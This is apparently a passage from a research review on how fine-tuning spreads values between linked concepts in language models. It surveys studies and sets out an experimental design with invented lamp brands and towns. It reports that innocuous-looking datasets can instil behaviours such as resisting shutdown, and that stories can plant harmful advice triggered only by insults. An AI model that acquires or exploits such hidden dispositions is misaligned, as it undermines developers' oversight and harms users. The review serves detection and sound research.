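The best forecaster used a language model to rate how consistently the data encouraged each misbehaviour. The highest rating served as a measure of how broadly the data might corrupt a model, and it correlated at 0.79 with the number of misbehaviours that increased. That rating and the general frequency of each misbehaviour contributed most to the forecast. The rating for the specific misbehaviour being forecast added little beyond these two.

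That pattern fits a shared representation better than separate chains. If each misbehaviour spread along its own links, a close match between the data and a particular misbehaviour should have improved the forecast. But the researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model that generally tends to pick bad options would seem to have many faults at once.

### Similarity and surprise in studies of facts

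Some of the clearest predictors come from experiments that change one fact in a model and check what happens to others. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of pairs of facts. A gradient lists how the probability of an answer would change with each weight. A small training step of size η on fact A changes the log-probability of fact B by roughly

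Δ log P(B) ≈ η × g(A) · g(B)

where g is the gradient of the log-probability. If the two gradients point the same way, learning A also makes B more probable. Qin and colleagues used a closely related measure, the cosine between the gradients of the two answers' probabilities, and found a correlation of up to 0.85 between it and how well a change in one fact carried over to related facts.

Edits did not always spread logically. After researchers edited models to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentence and its negation had very similar gradients, although their correct answers differ. A value could in principle spread in the same way to something that a person would consider its opposite.

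*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) found a better predictor that also takes less compute, the cosine similarity between two facts' activations in one middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, its rank correlation with how much editing one fact changed the other was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradients. It predicts how large a change will be but not whether a value will rise or fall, which a developer would also need to know.

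How surprising the new information is also matters. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each ending in one of 12 keywords. After a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. They measured this *priming* as

priming = average of P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

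over sentences on the same theme as the keyword, such as the colour of sand. A keyword whose probability rose from 0.01% to 1% in each sentence would score 100.

The best predictor was the keyword's probability in the new text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the text caused priming, and when it was higher, the text caused very little. This pattern appeared after just three presentations of the text, even with 20 training steps between them. Priming was much weaker for unrelated themes, so a new colour word affected other colours far more than countries or jobs.

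Sun and colleagues then tested whether surprise caused the priming. For the 48 texts with the strongest priming, they added versions that led up to the keyword gradually, which made it less surprising. Median priming fell by 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the PaLM 2 models still learned the original text. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, although the added sentences changed more than the keyword's probability.

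The study did not identify the mechanism by which surprising text causes more priming. One plausible explanation is that such text requires larger changes to the weights. This fits the results in PaLM 2, where priming rose along with memory for the text, but not those in Gemma and Llama, where it did not.

### How the predictors from conditioning compare

Animal experiments suggest several factors that should determine how far value spreads from X to A. Researchers have tested some of these factors in language models, though mostly with facts or general traits instead of a planted chain.

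| Factor in conditioning | Closest test in language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of A and X | Similar activations for two facts | Predicts the size of changes well |
| Strength of the link from A to X | Links between preferences and numbers in subliminal learning | Weak or no prediction |
| Strength of X's own value | Size of the change in the trained propensity | Moderate correlation with spillover |
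| Number of pairings | Repetitions of a text, or the share of flawed examples | Few are needed, and more may add little |
| Surprise | Probability of a keyword before training | Predicts priming, and reducing surprise reduces it |

Similarity is the best-supported predictor of which values move together, but the evidence is weaker for values than for facts. The activation measures in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* predicted changes in values only roughly, and much of their success may have come from a general shift in caution.

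The amount of training poorly predicts the strength of a value. Arora and colleagues had 3,590 preference pairs for justice and 15,758 for curiosity, yet when they combined training with a prompt, justice appeared in about 50% of answers and curiosity in 14%. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of sycophantic examples in ordinary chat data from zero to 50%, misbehaviour became only slightly more common. Neither experiment varied how often A appeared with X, so they don't show whether many pairings could reverse the effect, as happens in rats.

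The surprise result resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which an animal learns more from an outcome it did not expect. A test for blocking would allow a closer comparison. An experimenter could teach a model that one item predicts X, then present a second item alongside the first and check whether the second gains less value when X becomes valuable.

The strength of the link from A to X is the most important factor for a chain, but it has the least direct evidence. Zhao and Zhong's estimate of a chain predicted student models' preferences poorly in subliminal learning, but its links ran through arbitrary numbers, and those links may not behave like a link between a food and a country. The spillover experiments did not measure link strength separately from similarity, so a high correlation between two traits could reflect either a strong link or similarity.

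## How to test whether a value has travelled along a chain

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model through both stages of sensory preconditioning or second-order conditioning with invented items. A few come close. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, ran blocking, extinction and other conditioning procedures on attention layers, but the networks learned each pairing within a single input and their weights did not change. Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed striped patterns to an image network beside pleasant or unpleasant pictures until the patterns alone changed its ratings. *LECAT* (2026) describes a small model that learned language from children's stories containing invented groups, such as "valins", who are poor. Both of these studies involve a single link,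 with no middle term. Tan and colleagues used two stages, with names linked to languages, but measured which habits a model learned rather than whether a value spread.

### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration with invented scores. An experimenter makes up two brands of lamp, A and A′, and two towns, X and X′, because real brands and towns would already have reputations. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026), a study of how AI search engines repeat brand mentions, used 60 invented brands for this reason. Even an invented name may sound pleasant or resemble a real place, so the experimenter has the original model rate several dozen names and keeps those that score near 50 out of 100.

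In the first stage, the model trains on documents, such as bus timetables, planning notices and delivery records, that place the factory for A in X and the factory for A′ in X′. Baines and colleagues describe the usual way to build such a set, which is to start from one description of the invented world, split it into facts, and generate many kinds of document that agree about those facts. The experimenter writes each document once, then makes a copy with the other brand and town. Half the documents name the brand first and half name the town first, because a model may learn a link in only one direction.

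The documents must be neutral in tone as well as content. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories about a helper whose body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. The helper never said so and gave good advice about them, yet the trained assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often. A filter that removes only stated opinions would therefore miss cues like these. Matched copies also help, because any warmth left in the text benefits both brands equally.

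In the second stage, the same model trains on chats in which the assistant prefers X to other invented towns as a place to visit or hold a meeting. The chats never mention lamps or factories. X′ appears just as often, but only in neutral descriptions. X′ should not be the rejected option, because the model might then learn to rate X′ poorly and rate A′ lower too, which would exaggerate A's advantage.

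Both stages should train the same adapter or the same full set of weights. *Position* (2025), a paper about reusing trained adapters, argues that combining two adapters, each trained on one of two linked facts, would not give a model the indirect connection.

The experimenter scores all four items between the stages and again at the end:

| Item | After the documents | After training to like X | Change |
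|---|---|---|---|
| A, made in X | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| A′, made in X′ | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| X | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| X′ | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The propagated effect is the change in A minus the change in A′:

propagated effect = (58 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 3

effect on the town = (80 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 25

ratio = 3 / 25 = 0.12

Testing only A would show a rise of 8 points, but 5 of those points also appeared in a brand with no link to X. Under the chain rule, the ratio is the strength of the link from A to X. It could be this low even if the model always correctly states where A is made, because recalling a link is different from passing value along it.

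An effect of 3 points is easy to miss when results vary between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, four runs would give a 95% interval of about 6 points either side of the average, while sixteen would give about 2. Each run should repeat both stages with a new random seed. Most of the language-model experiments closest to this design trained each condition once, so they could have missed an effect of this size or mistaken noise for one.

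### Controls

The most important control is to swap the links, so that in other copies of the model A comes from X′ and A′ from X. If the link matters, the difference between A and A′ should change from +3 to −3. If it stays at +3, something about the name A is responsible. The effect of the link is half the change in this difference between the two versions, which is (3 − (−3))/2 = 3 in the first case and (3 − 3)/2 = 0 in the second. Training other copies to like X′ instead of X controls for peculiarities of the towns in the same way.

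Another set of copies reads documents that mention every brand and town equally often but never mention a brand and a town together. These copies correspond to the unpaired rats in conditioning experiments. If A still gains more than A′, the model may be responding to a resemblance between the names A and X.

To measure drift, some copies train on bland text instead of the preference chats, as in the experiments by Hunter and colleagues, because even bland training can favour one answer over another. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, each written from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless or capable (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*). Emotionally neutral reactions to the same events made three models choose replies expressing worthiness 14 to 24 percentage points more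 often. Reactions expressing worthiness added only another 5 to 17 points.

Reversing the stages turns the design into second-order conditioning. The experimenter must then test X again at the end, because thousands of neutral documents could weaken the model's preference for it. If the model works out the value of A only when asked about it, the two orders should give similar results as long as both links are still intact. A large difference would suggest that A gains its value during training.

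Before the second stage, the experimenter has to confirm that the model learned the links. It should be able to name the town from the brand and the brand from the town, and to use the link in tasks that don't mention it, such as estimating a delivery time. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues judge an implanted fact partly by whether it carries over to estimates several logical steps away.

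A model that passes these checks may still be unable to combine two facts. The documents could also state that the number 14 bus serves X and the number 27 serves X′. The experimenter then asks the model, without letting it reason in writing, which bus goes to the factory for A. If the model can't answer, a null result for liking may reflect a general failure to combine links.

One remedy is to train the model on two-step sentences about other invented brands and towns. Zhang and Chen did something similar, training on 10,000 two-step sentences about one set of invented facts and testing on a second set whose facts had appeared only separately. After such training, though, the experiment would show whether value can spread in a model prepared for it, not whether it normally does.

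The trained models also need a coherence check, such as Terry's method of asking models to explain their ratings. Every score starts near 50, so random answers would hide a real effect more often than they would produce a false one.

Test questions should share as little wording as possible with the preference chats. Wu and colleagues ranked their test items by how much more the target reply resembled the training text than the other replies did. The top third of items moved 39 points towards the trained belief, compared with 15 points for the bottom third.

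The experimenter should register the predictions in advance, including the smallest effect that would count as evidence. Wu and colleagues set out three accounts, each predicting a different pattern. If a model had learned only the wording of the reactions, its other answers should change in no particular direction. If it had become generally gloomy or cheerful, all the negative or all the positive beliefs should strengthen together. If it had acquired the belief, that belief should strengthen most.

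In all ten models, the trained belief became 14 to 24 points more common in kinds of answer that the training had not covered. General gloom or cheerfulness explained only part of the pattern. Wu and colleagues also predicted two effects on behaviour before testing them. One was that models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable would more often answer "I don't know" to questions they could answer correctly. These models did so about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

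### Taking the value away from the town

The extinction test from animal experiments needs one more stage, in which the model trains on chats that treat X neutrally. Suppose this lowers X's value from 80 to 55. If A's value falls from 58 to 55 and A′ stays at 55, the propagated effect has disappeared, which suggests that A's value depended on X's. If A stays at 58, it has probably acquired a value that doesn't depend on X's.

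To rule out ordinary forgetting, the experimenter gives other copies of the model the same amount of neutral training about an unrelated town. If A lost its advantage in the main test in a way that depended on X, A should keep that advantage in these copies.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because X may keep its value in some contexts. In animals, an extinguished response can reappear when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the response, and Qiao found a similar return in standard attention layers. A model might rate X neutrally in the format used for retraining but still favour it in others, which could keep A's value high. The experimenter should test X in several formats, including the one in which the model first learned to favour it.

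Another way to break the chain is to change the link and leave X alone. The model could be trained on new documents saying that both factories have moved to other towns. If A then loses its advantage while X remains popular, the model was using the link. Because the model has to revise a fact it learned earlier, the experimenter must check that it now gives the new locations.

### Varying the number of pairings

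To look for the reversal that many pairings cause in rats, the experimenter trains separate copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents that link A with X, and adds unrelated documents to keep the total constant. *Story Imprinting* did this with GPT-4.1, using sets of 6,000 stories in which none, 100 or 2,000 showed a helpful person giving harmful advice after an insult. With 100 such stories, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, so the smallest number of linking documents in the lamp experiment needs to be low.

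A reversal is most likely when the model learns to like X first, because it then reads many documents in which X appears with A and no praise follows. The experimenter should mix in more of the preference chats to keep the liking for X from wearing off.

If A's value had reversed, A would score below A′. Like an inhibitor in animals, it should also lower the model's rating of a liked thing when the two appear together.

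### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| A and A′ rise equally, and also rise after neutral training | Drift |
| A and A′ rise equally, but only after the model learns to like a town | A shared representation, such as general enthusiasm |
| A has an advantage before the model learns to like X | Documents or names that were not neutral |
| A rises more than A′ whichever town it comes from | Something about the name A |
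| A rises more than A′ after documents that never link them to towns | Resemblance between A and X |
| The brand linked to X rises more, and the advantage changes sides when the links do | A chain |
| The same, and the advantage disappears when X becomes neutral | A chain that the model follows when it judges A |
| The same, but the advantage survives when X becomes neutral | A chain that gave A its own value during training |
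| No advantage, although the model passes the bus test | Little or no spread of value through a usable link |
| No advantage, and the model fails the bus test | No conclusion, since the model may be unable to combine the links |
| A falls below A′ as pairings increase | A reversal like the one in rats |

Several of these results could occur together. In the invented scores, both brands rise by 5 points and A rises by another 3, so drift or a shared representation would explain 5 points of A's rise and a chain would explain the other 3.

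### How to measure liking

The result may depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand. When asked to name a running shoe, most models answered Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they tended to answer Brooks. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand that models most often recommended differed from the one they most often named, so the brand a model names is a poor measure of which brand it prefers.

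Training on X might make lamp A come up more often in the model's answers without making the model like it more. To tell these apart, the experimenter can ask which lamp a shop should promote and, separately, which it should stop selling. If the model likes A more, it should name A more often in answer to the first question and less often in answer to the second. If A is merely more prominent, the model should name it more often in answer to both.

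Forced choices can detect differences that rating scales miss. On standard rating-scale questionnaires, the models trained by Wu and colleagues became generally more positive or negative, but only choices between six replies separated beliefs about worth, relationships and competence. A direct choice between A and A′ would also be sensitive, but it can't show whether both have risen in value, so the test should also include choices between each of them and unrelated lamps.

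The options should appear in every order, because models that have only been pretrained tend to favour the first brand in a list. Parikh also compared the probabilities models assigned to brands with the answers they generated. The two mostly agreed, but in OLMo 3 7B the answers changed at a later training stage than the probabilities. An experimenter who uses probabilities should confirm the main result with generated answers.

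A behavioral test could give the model a budget to stock a shop with lamps of equal price and quality, and count how many of each kind it orders. This is further from the training format and closer to what a developer cares about, but it will probably be noisier, so it needs more trials.

If a second model judges written answers, the experimenter should first replace the brand names with neutral labels, so that any preference the judge has for a name can't affect the score. A model that graded answers during training should not also judge the test, since the trained model may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, using one judge for their automated dataset search and different ones for the final scores.

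A score of 95 has little room to rise. The stretched scale that Hunter and colleagues used allows for this, but it also magnifies the judge's small errors in scores near either end.

In one analysis, Hunter and colleagues ignored near-zero effects on a trait if more than half its original scores were at most 5 or at least 95, because they considered such a trait too close to an end of the scale. Choosing names whose scores start near 50 avoids most of this problem.

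### Whether a narrowly trained model is a fair stand-in

A model that has just been trained on thousands of documents about lamps and towns differs from a commercial assistant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts, risky financial advice or number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. They ran each model and its original on random web text and computed the difference between their activations. This difference contained information about the training data, even on the first few tokens. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered an unrelated request with a recipe.

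An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that couldn't see them did so for 39%, even after 50 exchanges with each model. Training that resembled ordinary chat tuning left few or no traces.

If X is active in the background of every conversation, it may activate A far more often than it would in a model that learned the same facts among millions of others. This is a serious objection to most experiments on how values spread, including those with cheeses, sports teams and insecure code. Comparing A with A′ removes any trace that both brands share, but not one that comes from learning to like X.

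Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With two unrelated texts per training example, text produced by adding the difference was hardly more similar to the training data than ordinary answers were.

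However, the mixture made models learn the intended facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues could not rule out other artefacts.

The lamp experiment should therefore be run with several proportions of unrelated text, checking the links and the liking for X each time. If both remain strong while A's advantage disappears, the effect probably depended on narrow training. A more realistic version would put the documents into midtraining and scatter the preference chats through a normal instruction dataset. A narrowly trained model can still show that a chain is possible, but it is weak evidence about how strong the chain would be in a commercial system.

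### Checks before and after a real training run

Developers can use parts of the design even though they can't invent the items in a real dataset. Before training, they can ask the original model what it associates with the thing they want it to favour. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to recommend a region's food might list the region's companies, politicians and religious groups as A, and comparable companies and politicians from elsewhere as A′.

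Reading the data is not enough to predict its effects. Ye and colleagues used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers tested on 64 of them were right 63% of the time when asked to identify a behaviour the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people may do better on ordinary data. Asking a strong model for likely side effects is still an easy precaution.

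A trial run on a small model may also help. Ye and colleagues optimised their datasets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and many of the datasets had the same effects in larger models and other model families. The problem also occurs outside artificial data. They cite a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect discovered after the model's release.

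Searching training data for the names of sensitive items can miss the source of a change. Parikh found that preference optimisation moved models 11 to 24 points towards the recommended brands in three open training pipelines. Yet in 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3, the preferred answer named one of these brands in response to a relevant request only three times.

GPT-4o rated the training answers for Tülu 3, and the model's choices moved 8 points towards brands that GPT-4o recommends. Developers should therefore test the preferences of any model that writes or grades their training data.

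Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning seemed benign. The results are easier to interpret when compared with those of a copy that received the same amount of neutral training. The tests should include items linked to the target, matched items with no link, and apparent opposites, since Arora and colleagues found that training on one value sometimes brought out contrasting ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used unrelated statements as a control and found that implanted beliefs also changed a model's confidence in related statements.

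The tests should also vary the setting. When Wu and colleagues removed the instruction used in training or replaced it with a standard assistant instruction, their models showed 44% to 88% of the original effect. In *Story Imprinting*, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 harmful stories never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, so a developer who tested only polite conversations would have found nothing wrong.
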